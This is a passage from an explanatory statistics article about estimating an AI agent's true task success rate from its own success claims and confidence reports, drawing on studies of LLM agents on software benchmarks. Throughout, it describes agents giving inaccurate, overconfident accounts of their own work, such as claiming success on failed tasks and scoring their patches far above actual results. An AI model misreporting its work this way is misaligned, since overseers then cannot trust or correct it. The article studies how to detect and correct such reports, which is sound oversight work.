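The required cause explains why some people with the marker stay healthy, and the alternative cause explains why some people without it fall ill. The researchers changed how common the marker and the two causes were, varying one, two or all three at a time, which gave seven scenarios. Sensitivity and specificity did not both stay fixed in any of them. According to the conditions they derive, a change in how common the required cause is affects specificity but not sensitivity. The predictive values, meaning the chance of disease given each marker result, stayed fixed only when the marker's frequency was the only thing that changed.

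Small changes in the error rates can be enough to mislead the correction. In their numerical example, the marker, required cause and alternative cause have frequencies of 25%, 30% and 15% in the old population and 30%, 40% and 20% in the new one. Sensitivity barely changes, from 69.0% to 68.2%, and specificity falls from 80.4% to 78.2%. Estimating the new prevalence from the marker's frequency then gives these results:

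| Assumption | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity stay fixed | 21% |
| Predictive values stay fixed | 12% |
| True prevalence | 17.6% |

An agent's forecast before it starts work resembles this kind of marker. For its reports afterwards, the paper's brief remark on diagnostic tests is more relevant. There the disease helps cause the test result:

positive result = (disease or something that mimics it) and whatever the test needs to work.

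Suppose the last condition holds for 90% of the agent's tasks, and misleading signs that make failed work look successful are present in a third of them. If these conditions are independent of each other and of the outcome, the agent's sensitivity is 90% and its false positive rate is 0.90 × ⅓, or 30%. If the misleading signs spread to half of the tasks, the false positive rate rises to 45%, as in the example with a true success rate of 20%. Van Amsterdam's argument that diagnostic models keep their error rates therefore holds only if these other causes also stay stable.

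The study by Sadatsafavi and colleagues used only theory and simulation, so it doesn't show how often such changes happen in practice. Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) used real data in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*. They trained chest X-ray classifiers for three conditions on each of three datasets, then tested them on the other two. They estimated accuracy with average confidence, thresholded confidence, difference of confidences and variants of the last two. Their estimates were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points on new images from the same dataset and about 5 points on images from the others.

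These methods work best when scores keep their meaning, so their errors on the real data don't directly test whether reporting behaviour stayed fixed. Two simulations distinguish these two conditions better. In the first, Flühmann and colleagues varied the share of patients with fluid around the lungs from 5% to 95%, starting from a natural rate of 38%. They resampled images by diagnosis, so sensitivity and specificity stayed constant, and a correction based on fixed error rates would have suited the shift. All the estimators performed poorly, especially on measures that depend on prevalence, such as accuracy.

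It would not have suited the second. The researchers added white bars to some images so that, in 80% of the training images, bars were present if the patient had the disease and absent if not. The classifiers learned to rely on the bars. When the researchers reduced the share of images that followed this pattern while keeping the disease rate fixed, sensitivity and specificity both fell. The estimators detected the decline but underestimated its size.

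The link between the bars and illness also changes, although Flühmann and colleagues call this a covariate shift. At a disease rate of 38%, about 71% of patients whose images have bars are ill when the bars match the diagnosis in 80% of images, but only 13% are ill when the bars match in 20%. The usual corrections assume that either the disease rate among patients with similar images or the mix of images within each diagnosis stays fixed, and here both change.

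### Sparse joint shift as a partial repair

In the X-ray simulation, the images still have the same distribution among patients with the same diagnosis and the same bars, or lack of them. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, call this kind of change sparse joint shift. The joint distribution of the outcome and a few features may change in any way, as long as the other features keep their old distribution given the outcome and those few features. Prior-probability shift is the special case in which only the outcome may change this way.

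If the developers know which feature shifted, they can use a procedure Tasche describes. They split the old and new tasks by that feature, correct the claimed rate within each group, and average the results, weighted by each group's share of the deployment tasks. Suppose the agent's tasks are bug fixes and database migrations, and a third of its test failures were bug fixes.

| Tasks | Sensitivity in testing | False positive rate in testing | Deployment tasks | Claimed rate | Corrected success rate |
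|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 90% | 10% | 200 | 50% | 50% |
| Migrations | 90% | 40% | 800 | 55% | 30% |
| Average of the two groups | | | 1,000 | 54% | 34% |
| Both groups pooled | 90% | 30% | 1,000 | 54% | 40% |

The pooled correction is six points too high because most failures now come from migrations, which the agent judges less accurately. Edwards and colleagues advise epidemiologists to let error rates vary with any characteristic that affects them. Tasche gives the example of an infection test whose error rates differ between populations but stay the same within each combination of age group and gender.

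This repair requires every group in the old data to contain both checked successes and checked failures, and the agent's claims must distinguish them within that group. Finer groups make the assumption more plausible but leave fewer labels for estimating each error rate.

When nobody knows which features shifted, Chen and colleagues' method, SEES, searches for them. It reweights the old labelled cases so that their inputs resemble the new ones, using weights that depend only on the outcome and a few features. The reweighted cases then give an estimate of the model's new accuracy.

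The answer is unique only if the remaining features still distinguish the outcomes, whichever small set of features the method considers. This requires the outcomes' distributions over the remaining features to be linearly independent. That can't be guaranteed if more than half of the features can shift, because two rival explanations might then have no stable features in common.

Chen and colleagues illustrate SEES with COVID-19 test data in which they raised the positive rate from 40% to 80% among older people and from 40% to 50% among younger people. The overall age distribution hardly changed, although the distributions of most other features did, so comparing features one at a time wouldn't have identified age. SEES correctly identified age and estimated that the classifier's accuracy had changed by 16.7 percentage points, close to the true change of 15.5. Confusion-matrix inversion,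 which assumes prior-probability shift, gave an estimate of 26.3 points, and a method that assumes covariate shift gave 1.6.

Chen and colleagues constructed that shift to satisfy their assumption. They also tested two versions of SEES on real differences between US states or between years. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset | SEES for continuous features | SEES for discrete features | Confusion-matrix inversion | Covariate-shift method |
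|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, by state | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income, by state | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance, by year | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

The paper says that SEES consistently beats both alternatives, but on the insurance data its discrete version did slightly worse than confusion-matrix inversion. On that dataset, SEES reduced error by up to 66% relative to the covariate-shift method, which is the headline figure, but by at most 19% relative to confusion-matrix inversion. SEES also did slightly worse than confusion-matrix inversion when only the base rate changed, and its errors often grew as more features shifted.

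Tasche considers the choice of features an open problem when theory doesn't supply it, and doubts that the search methods Chen and colleagues propose are reliable. For an agent, the features must also be visible before anyone checks the work, so developers can group tasks by programming language or length, but not by whether a failure was obvious or subtle. If subtle failures become more common within every group, or an update changes the agent's reports in every group, correcting each group separately will still give the wrong success rate.

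## What unlabeled checks can detect, and what a few labels add

The assumption that reporting behaviour stays fixed can fail in many ways, so developers would want to test it before relying on the 40% estimate. The deployment reports allow one test, which can show that the assumption is false but not that it is true.

### The mixture-fit test

If reporting behaviour has not changed since testing, the deployment reports must be a mixture of the patterns that failures and successes produced in testing. These patterns are the first and last rows of the table below.

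With only two kinds of report, this requirement excludes very little, because every claimed rate between 30% and 90% fits some success rate. With three kinds, one observed number is left after estimating the success rate, and it can be used to check the fit.

| Success rate | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 20% | 58% | 22% | 20% |
| 40% | 46% | 24% | 30% |
| 60% | 34% | 26% | 40% |
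| 100% | 10% | 30% | 60% |

On a graph, these mixtures lie on a straight line between the failure pattern and the success pattern, and the agent's counts of 460, 240 and 300 fall exactly on that line. Counts of 460, 340 and 200 would give the same claimed rate of 54%, so the claims formula would still return 40%. But no mixture contains 34% medium reports, and estimating from the high reports alone would give a success rate of 20%.

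We can check this without estimating the success rate. Five times the medium share, minus the high share, is 90 points for both successes and failures, so it must be 90 for any mixture of them. The altered counts give 150. A goodness-of-fit test checks whether sampling error in the old and new data could explain such a gap. This gap is about five standard errors, too large for sampling error to be a plausible explanation. With more levels, the usual test finds the best-fitting mixture and adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count.

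Smaller changes are easy to miss. If 36 of the agent's 300 high reports became medium, the test would detect the change only about half the time at the usual 5% threshold.

Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, propose testing a weaker condition than full prior-probability shift. Only the output used in the correction has to keep its distribution among successes and among failures, so the correction can still be valid when the test of full prior-probability shift fails. For example, an agent that had merely become more reluctant to say "high" could produce the counts of 460, 340 and 200 while claiming success at the same rates as before, both when it succeeded and when it failed. The 40% estimate from its claims would still be right. The claims alone couldn't confirm that, because two possible reports give only one independent proportion, and the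 estimate already uses it.

Lipton and colleagues describe a check that can also use other features of the tasks. It reweights the old labelled tasks to match the estimated success rate, then compares them with the new ones. For the agent, each old success gets a weight of 0.57 and each old failure a weight of 2, which reproduces the report counts of 460, 240 and 300. If the reweighted tasks still differed from the new ones in length or programming language, the assumption would fail for those features.

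Their better-known test instead compares the model's outputs on old and new data to detect a change in the base rate, assuming that reporting behaviour stays fixed. If the agent's success rate fell to 50% but its false positive rate rose to 54%, so that it still claimed success on 72% of tasks, the test would find no change.

### Why passing proves little

The covariate-shift estimate of 58% could still be correct even if the data pass the test, because covariate shift is compatible with any mix of reports, including one that happens to fall on the line.

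How strongly passing the test supports fixed reporting behaviour depends on which changes in the mix of tasks the developers think plausible. If every way of dividing the 540 claims between medium and high were equally likely under covariate shift, only about one in seven would pass. Passing would then be moderate evidence, and passing with ten levels could be stronger evidence. But real changes in the mix of tasks don't make every division equally likely.

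More levels don't help with failures the agent can't notice. If unnoticed failures produce the same reports as successes, adding these failures moves the counts along the line, so the earlier example with a true success rate of 20% would fit perfectly and pass the check.

### Stating a range of error rates

Developers who can't establish that the error rates are unchanged can say how far they might have moved and report every success rate that follows. This is a sensitivity analysis, where "sensitivity" refers to how much the answer depends on the assumptions. For a claimed rate of 54%, the formula gives:

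| Share of successes claimed | Share of failures claimed | Possible success rates |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 40% |
| 85% to 95% | 25% to 35% | 32% to 48% |
| 80% to 100% | 20% to 40% | 23% to 57% |
| 75% to 100% | 15% to 45% | 16% to 65% |

Raising either error rate lowers the estimated success rate here, so the lowest estimate comes from the highest values of both. These ranges leave out sampling error, which would widen them.

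Old results for different kinds of task are one source for the range of error rates. In the previous section's example, the agent claimed success on 10% of failed bug fixes and 40% of failed migrations. With a sensitivity of 90% for both, false positive rates between those two figures give corrected success rates from 28% to 55%. A new model may need a wider range, because error rates can also differ between models. In Fiedler's biology test, the judge Mistral Large approved 75% of the correct answers from Gemma 3 12B and 99% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B.

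Working backwards from a decision is sometimes more useful. Suppose the developers would withdraw the agent if it succeeded on less than 30% of tasks. With sensitivity unchanged, the false positive rate would have to rise from 30% to 39% for the success rate to be that low. The developers may find it easier to judge whether a nine-point rise is plausible than to choose a range in advance.

### What 100 checked outcomes can settle

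Checking the outcomes of 100 randomly chosen deployment tasks gives the success rate to within about 10 percentage points, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is 40%, this interval will exclude 58% in about 96% of samples, and if the true rate is 58%, it will exclude 40% about as often. The sample could also show that both figures are wrong, for example if only 25% of the sampled tasks succeeded.

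The correction based on 1,000 old labels had a margin of 7.5 points. About 166 fresh labels would give the same margin without assuming anything about how the agent reports its results. Vaz and colleagues prove that, when reports are plentiful, the error shrinks at the same rate with old labels as with fresh ones. But the error is still larger for the same number of labels, because the correction divides by the gap between sensitivity and the false positive rate.

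They also give a way to combine the two estimates. In the example, combining 100 fresh labels with the old correction would give a margin of about 6 points. The developers should compare the two estimates first, because averaging would carry any bias in the correction into the result. If the fresh labels gave 58% and the correction 40%, the gap would be nearly three standard errors, which would be good evidence that the model's reporting behaviour had changed.

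Developers who only want to choose between the two anchors can check fewer tasks by sampling only those with medium reports. These tasks should succeed 78% of the time under one anchor and 50% under the other, the largest gap among the three report levels. Checking about 38 of them would distinguish the anchors as well as checking 100 random tasks, but it would not give the overall success rate if both anchors were wrong.

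Checking whether new confidence scores are better than old ones also requires fresh labels. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) adjust a model's confidence without labels from the new population, but they use labels from that population to decide whether to adopt the adjusted scores. Their rule multiplies one factor per labelled prompt, and each factor exceeds 1 when the new score has the lower squared error. It adopts the new scores only if the product becomes large enough, which limits the chance of adopting scores that are no improvement. In 47,400 replays, this rule adopted scores with lower error on held-out data 43% of the time, compared with 15% for a more conservative bound.

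If reporting behaviour has stayed fixed, replacing the agent's 25%, 78% and 93% with 9%, 50% and 80% would lower the average squared error by 0.036. With 100 labels, that gain is only about 2.2 standard errors, so a sample of that size would often be enough to detect it, but not always.

### Combining a few labels with many reports

The developers would still have reports on the tasks they didn't check. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses them to reduce the error from a small labelled sample. For the agent's claims, the estimate is

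success rate in the labelled tasks + λ × (claimed rate in the other tasks − claimed rate in the labelled tasks).

Suppose 44 of the 100 checked tasks succeeded, and the agent had claimed success on 60 of them. It claimed success on 480 of the other 900 tasks, or 53%. The checked tasks have a higher rate of claimed successes than the rest, so they probably have a higher rate of real successes too. The original method sets λ to 1 and lowers the estimate from 44% to 37%. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that minimises the variance, which here is 0.52 and gives an estimate of 40.5%.

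The formulas in Chen and colleagues give the following margins if the true rate is 40% and the agent's error rates are unchanged:

| Method | Labels | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Error-rate correction | 1,000 old | ±7.5 points |
| PPI++ | 100 fresh | ±8.0 points |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 100 fresh | ±9.4 points |
| Average of the labels | 100 fresh | ±9.6 points |
| Error-rate correction | 100 fresh | ±14.2 points |

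With the best λ, the agent's claims improve the estimate about as much as 46 extra labels would. Using the fresh labels only to measure error rates gives a worse estimate than ignoring the claims and averaging the labels.

How much the reports help depends on the squared correlation between reports and outcomes. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends a value of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The value is 0.35 for the agent's claims and 0.40 for its three confidence levels. The estimate of λ is also noisy in very small samples. Arawjo's software adjusts the weight to allow for this and reports no statistics with fewer than 15 labels. Fifteen labels without the reports would give the agent's success rate only to within about 25 percentage points.

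### Why the labels must come from deployment

If the developers put their old labels into the same formula, it becomes

70% + λ × (54% − 72%),

and the choice of λ now determines the answer.

| λ | Estimate | What must have stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | The success rate |
| 0.63 | 59% | How often claimed successes and reported failures are real successes |
| 1 | 52% | The gap between the claimed rate and the success rate |
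| 1.67 | 40% | Sensitivity and the false positive rate |

Lee and colleagues list the same four assumptions behind existing estimators. Fiedler proves that the last row is the error-rate correction, with λ equal to one divided by Youden's J. Prediction-powered inference with old labels therefore isn't an assumption-free alternative to that correction. If the labelled tasks are a random sample of deployment, the two claimed rates in the formula are equal on average. The term containing λ then averages zero, so any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate, and the choice of λ affects only precision.

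### Two comparisons using AI judges

In the earlier comparison by Chen and colleagues, PPI++ gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide, much narrower than those from error-rate correction. But simply averaging the 41 to 49 human votes used as labels would give 90% intervals of about 23 to 26 points. The judges' grades therefore don't seem to have helped, which is unsurprising because their squared correlation with the votes was at most about 0.2. The result is good evidence against using error-rate correction with weak judges and fresh labels, but it doesn't show that the judges were worth using.

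In Fiedler's test of reused error rates, the shared correction measured the judge's errors only on Qwen's answers and applied them to both Qwen and Gemma. PPI++ used the same number of labels, split between the two models, while a separate error-rate correction for each model used twice as many labels in total. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw grades | Shared correction | Separate corrections | PPI++ |
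|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |

The shared correction was further from the truth than the raw grades in all four cases, and its 95% intervals all lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. Separate corrections avoided that false confidence, but the interval for biology with Mistral Large ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ was close to the truth in maths and got the direction right in biology, but it overstated Gemma's lead in biology by 9 to 10 points. Fiedler split the questions into labelled and unlabelled sets at random only once, so some of that error may be due to chance.

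In maths, the interval for the difference in each judge's J between the two models included zero. A developer who therefore used the same error rates for both models would still have wrongly concluded that Qwen was better. As with the mixture-fit test, failing to find a difference didn't show that the error rates were the same.

### A correction that barely helped

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists. It compared a neutral follow-up prompt, which asked the model to reconsider, with one that insisted the thing existed and asked for an unhedged answer. According to an automatic scorer, the rate of unsupported claims was 11.3 percentage points higher with the insistent prompt. Correcting each prompt's rate separately reduced the difference to 3.2 points. The difference was 7.0 points according to the study's reference,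 a language model that rated all the responses.

The corrected difference between the two prompts, which the paper describes as close to the reference, is off by 3.8 points, hardly better than the raw difference, which is off by 4.3. The correction made the rate for each prompt less accurate. It moved the neutral rate from 39.7% to 37.2%, against a reference of 40.0%, and the insistent rate from 51.0% to 40.3%, against a reference of 47.0%. The difference improved slightly only because both corrected rates were too low and their errors partly cancelled.

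The false positive rate for the insistent prompt is based on only 28 labelled responses. The corrected difference has a 95% interval from −14.6 to +19.7 points, which includes the raw figure, the reference and zero.

### Which outcomes to check

The calculations for fresh labels require a random sample of deployment tasks. The developers can check some kinds of task more often than others, provided every task has a known, nonzero chance of selection and they weight each result by the inverse of that chance. For example, if they check half of the medium reports and a tenth of the rest, each checked medium report counts as two tasks and every other checked report counts as ten.

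Neither user complaints nor audits of suspicious cases meet this condition. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, an audit that favoured difficult responses found that 67% of the scorer's positive labels for the neutral prompt were correct, compared with 96% in a balanced sample. Difficult cases can reveal kinds of failure, but they can't be used to estimate the error rate on ordinary cases without further assumptions.

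Labels on related tasks also provide less information than labels on the same number of independent tasks. Dey and colleagues treat all answers to a prompt as one sampling unit because those answers often share mistakes. If the 100 labels came from 20 users with five tasks each, and outcomes for the same user had a correlation of 0.3, they would provide about as much information as 45 independent labels, and the margin of error would be 14 points instead of 10.

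Some outcomes take time to appear. If the true success rate is 40% and another 10% of tasks seem to succeed but fail a week later, labels collected on the first day would give a success rate of 50%. Developers can avoid this by choosing the sample at the start and waiting the same length of time for every outcome. Using whichever labels arrive first would favour the outcomes that are quickest to recognise. But waiting means the estimate describes an earlier mix of tasks, so developers may have to rely on a correction from old labels while they wait.

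Checking can also require a lot of labelling. The audit of 300 matched cases in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* took 2,400 ratings, because two raters each labelled responses to four prompts for each case.

Checked outcomes can also be wrong. If human checkers approved 95% of real successes and 10% of failures, they would measure the agent's success rate as 44% instead of 40%, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't remove the error. A second checker can reveal disagreements but not mistakes that both checkers make. In the same study, the two language-model raters disagreed on fewer than 5% of labels, yet the second rater's labels gave a difference of 10.7 points between the prompts, much closer to the uncorrected 11.3 than to the corrected 3.2.

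## Evidence from language models and AI agents

### How far agents' confidence is from their results

The agent in the running example was calibrated in testing, but real agents often start out badly overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues gave GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. A second copy of each model, which could read and search the code but not change it, then estimated the chance that the first copy's work was correct.

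The researchers asked for this estimate before, during and after the work. Beforehand, they gave the second copy only the task and the existing code. During the work they also gave it the steps taken so far, and afterwards they gave it the finished patch. In a final version, they told it to look for bugs in the patch before giving a number.

| Average confidence | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
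|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Claude's average self-report ranged from 17% to 64% for the same 100 tasks, so old error rates apply only to reports that developers collect at the same point and with the same question.

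Claude's loss of confidence during a run was almost useless for predicting whether the run would succeed. Its confidence fell in 97% of runs, by an average of 46 points when the run succeeded and 38 when it failed. Stopping runs after a sharp drop in confidence would have stopped a slightly larger share of the successful runs than of the failed ones.

Asking the models to look for bugs lowered average confidence by 12 to 15 points and raised the cost of the check from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. GPT's confidence fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so the prompt mostly subtracted a constant. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on failures than on successes, which suggests that the prompt exposed some real faults, but with only 100 tasks neither difference was statistically significant. Platt scaling, which needs checked outcomes, reduced GPT's calibration error to 1 point,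 compared with 30 for the bug-finding prompt.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than an agent's difficulty in telling its successes from its failures. When the models gave their confidence after the work, a randomly chosen success got higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure 58% of the time for GPT, 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini. Guessing would give 50%. Estimates made before the work did slightly better, at 62%, 64% and 53%, though these differences could be due to chance. The invented agent would score about 85%.

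These figures limit what any correction could achieve. If higher confidence never means a lower chance of success, then at every cutoff

Youden's J ≤ 2 × (chance that a success outscores a failure) − 1.

J is at most 0.10 for Claude's estimates after the work. With the running example's sample sizes, a J of 0.1 gave a margin of 45 points either side of the corrected success rate, so the correction would be nearly useless even if Claude's reporting behaviour never changed. GPT's recalibrated scores have a similar weakness. They barely separate successes from failures, so they end up near 35% for every task, and their average would hardly move if the new tasks were much harder.

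Using several models wouldn't have helped much. Before the work began, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A method that infers accuracy from agreement would have estimated high accuracy for the models. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

Kaddour and colleagues also had GPT and Gemini assess each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT's average estimated chance of success was 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's was 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. The paper describes this as self-preference in GPT and the opposite in Gemini. A simpler reading is that both models rated GPT's patches higher, and GPT succeeded more often on the full set of tasks. All four averages were far too high.

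### When a newer model errs in the other direction

A developer might hope to measure an agent's overconfidence once and subtract it from later reports. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) is mainly about whether agents can manage their working time, but it includes a preliminary experiment in which agents estimated how well they had done on a task. They had to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. The true score was the share of hidden tests that the new program passed, so the agents were estimating a percentage, not a chance of success.

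Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both overrated their work by an average of 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, several times giving itself a score in the mid-90s when the actual score was below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points.

Self-scores may have stayed about the same from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 while the work improved. Opus 4.8 passed 65% of the tests on average and overestimated its score by about 20 points, so its average self-score was about 85%. Opus 5 had an accuracy of 97%, and it gave itself 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. Subtracting the 20 points learned from Opus 4.8 would lower that 86% to 66%, more than 30 points too low on both runs.

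The researchers changed the question along with the models, which could explain part of the difference. The older pair had to print a score before stopping, while the newer pair answered a separate question afterwards. However, changing the question would make an old correction unreliable, just as changing the model would. Opus 5's estimates also weren't always modest. On one very large program, it and Sol both guessed around 70%, but Opus 5 scored 7% and Sol scored 14.5%.

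Another test from the same paper shows how much an agent's report can depend on the evidence available to it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long their finished runs had taken. With the session's records available, Sol's answers were off by a typical factor of 1.07. After the researchers removed timestamps and other clues about time, the factor was 5.4. The runs themselves were unchanged, as in the earlier example of the agent whose test logs disappeared.

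### A direct test of correction without labels

*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) tested whether the expectation-maximisation algorithm can correct a deployed language model's confidence. The tests were mainly on Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option.

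The algorithm starts from the old share of each class. For a classifier trained on the task, that share comes from the training labels. Jev has no such labels, so Iqbal and colleagues used an implicit prior instead, the model's average probability for each class over a set of old, unlabelled examples.

The implicit prior can work better than the true shares. On a set of financial sentences, Jev gave "neutral" an average probability of 41%, although 59.5% of the sentences were neutral. If nothing changed, a new batch would again average 41%. An algorithm that started from 41% would correctly find no shift, but one that started from 59.5% would wrongly infer that neutral sentences had become less common and lower "neutral" probabilities that were already too low.

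The measurements are consistent with this reasoning. Under simulated shift, Jev's calibration error on the financial sentences was 10.7 points without correction, 8.9 with the implicit prior and 17.2 with the true shares. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for uncalibrated image classifiers, so the better starting point seems to depend on how the scores are wrong.

The implicit prior is still an approximation. For the overconfident version of the agent in the running example, it gave the earlier estimate of 48% instead of 40%.

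For the main test, Iqbal and colleagues drew 50 new sets of class shares and resampled the labelled test examples of five datasets to match each set. Two datasets contain requests to digital assistants, and the other three contain financial sentences, offensive posts and questions to sort by type. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points.

| Dataset | Error without any shift | Change due to correction under shift |
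|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 (assistant requests) | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| HWU64 (assistant requests) | 3.6 | +0.1 |
| TREC-6 (question types) | 4.2 | −1.1 |
| FPB (financial sentences) | 9.5 | −2.7 |
| HateXplain (offensive posts) | 27.9 | −1.8 |

Only the last two changes were statistically significant after adjustment for the 35 planned tests. The 2.7 points also seem slightly inflated by chance, since the average improvement over 2,000 sets of class shares was 1.7 points on the financial sentences and 2.0 on the offensive posts. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size, because the correction helped on both datasets in each of five further groups of 50 shifts.

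The gains are small because most of Jev's error was unrelated to the shift. On HateXplain, Jev gave at least 90% confidence to almost half of the posts, and only 67% of those answers were right. The label-free correction reduced the error under shift from 27.1 points to 25.4, while bias-corrected temperature scaling followed by expectation-maximisation reduced it to 7.1.

That larger gain didn't require labels from the shifted data. The scaling used 1,921 labelled posts from before the shift, and expectation-maximisation then used the unlabelled new posts. The developers in the running example are in the same situation, with 1,000 old labels. The 7.1 figure is the relevant comparison for them, because the 25.4 figure assumes no labels from any period.

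Even so, both results are close to a best case, because resampling by class guarantees that the anchoring assumption holds, as Iqbal and colleagues acknowledge, and the right answer was always among the options. The correction multiplies probabilities, so it can't raise a probability of zero, and Jev assigned exactly zero to the right answer on 0.4% to 7% of examples, depending on the dataset.

The experiment also shows why a developer, who faces one particular shift, can't rely on an average over shifts. Iqbal and colleagues set a confidence cutoff that accepted 80% of the old examples, then measured the error rate among accepted answers. For uncorrected Jev on the financial sentences, that rate rose only from 20.5% to 20.9% on average. On HateXplain, however, a single shift raised it by as much as 22 points.

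### Moving a predictor to an agent it has never seen

A developer could train a separate program to predict whether an agent will succeed, instead of asking the agent about its own work. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) checked whether such a predictor stays calibrated on a new agent. The predictor reads an agent's actions and their results, and stops the run once it is at least 95% sure of success or failure. It learns from the checked outcomes of other agents and needs none from the new agent.

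The data came from ten agents attempting 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, another software benchmark. Cao trained the predictor on nine agents and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each agent. When the predictor was confident of success, its average score across all the agents was only 1.9 points above the actual success rate. For GPT-5 mini, however, only 78% of the 235 runs that the predictor stopped as successes had succeeded, and its average score was 18.6 points too high.

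Cao then adjusted the scores to each new agent's base rate, using the same odds formula as in prior-probability shift. He calculated that rate from the agent's actual outcomes, but a developer without new labels would have to estimate it. For predictions of failure, the correction reduced the average error across all agents from 10.6 points to 4.2, but the error for GPT-5 mini fell only to 14.2.

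In a stricter test, Cao left out two agents at a time, so that the same predictor scored both. Most pairs had similar errors after correction, with a median difference of 1.8 points for predictions of success and 3.9 for predictions of failure. Both medians were below the 5 points Cao had chosen in advance as a sign of a widespread problem.

Two errors recurred regardless of which other agents the predictor was trained on. Predictions of success for GPT-5 mini were about 14 points too high, and predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 were about 11 points too high. Raising the confidence cutoff from 90% to 97.5% increased the first error from 11 to 17 points.

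Knowing the exact new success rate was therefore not enough for these two agents. If the predictor was calibrated on the old agents at the moment it stopped a run, the remaining errors mean that the new agents' successes or failures looked different from the old agents', which violates the assumption of prior-probability shift. Transfer worked well for most agents, but a developer couldn't have identified the two exceptions without checking outcomes.

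Cao couldn't confirm the pattern on a second benchmark, TerminalBench. The predictor stopped none of GPT-5 mini's runs there as successes because its confidence was never high enough. It stopped 45 of Claude's runs as failures, with an error of 6 points, but the interval, from −11 to +26, is too wide to confirm the original error or rule it out.

### Teaching a model to report better confidence

Developers can also try to improve the reports themselves. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) uses checked answers to train a model to state its confidence twice, once before it starts reasoning and once after it answers. If the model solves a problem in six of ten attempts, the target for the first number is 60% in every attempt. The target for the second is 100% in the six correct attempts and 0% in the other four. The model loses reward in proportion to the squared distance from each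 target.

The first number is a prognosis of the kind described earlier, and the second is closer to a diagnosis. On a mathematics benchmark, this training reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's calibration error by 52.5% compared with the best method in which the model states its confidence only once. Finlay and colleagues also tested the method on other kinds of question without retraining. Of the methods compared, it had the lowest calibration error on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it was competitive but not the best. These results rank the method against other training methods, but they don't limit how wrong the model's confidence could be on a new kind of task.

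Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, use no checked answers. Their method asks a model each practice question twice and records whether the two answers agree. Among many questions with the same confidence score, the share of agreeing pairs shows how consistent the model is at that score, though one pair is weak evidence about a single question. The method then fits a rising curve from confidence score to agreement rate, and in deployment the model needs to answer each question only once.

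Zollo and colleagues prove that the new scores approach the model's true consistency as the number of practice questions grows, if the new questions come from the same population. The guarantee doesn't cover correctness. Suppose a model gives the same right answer every time to half of the questions, the same wrong answer every time to 30%, and a different wrong answer each time to the rest. Two answers to the same question would agree 80% of the time on average. Scores that matched this consistency would average 80%, but the model's success rate would be 50%.

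In practice, agreement was often a useful guide. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset with no shift, the method reduced average calibration error from 20 points to 7 or 8, depending on the version. A similar method that used checked answers reduced it to 5. Zollo and colleagues then fitted the curve on one language or dataset and used it on another, which removes the guarantee. The table gives the calibration errors in points.

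| Method | New languages | New maths dataset | New question-answering dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own token probabilities | 13.5 | 10.1 | 29.0 |
| Agreement curve fitted to those probabilities | 8.1 | 14.0 | 18.0 |
| Agreement curve with a learned score | 7.6 | 9.5 | 15.7 |
| 100 extra answers to every new question | 4.5 | 3.5 | 14.1 |

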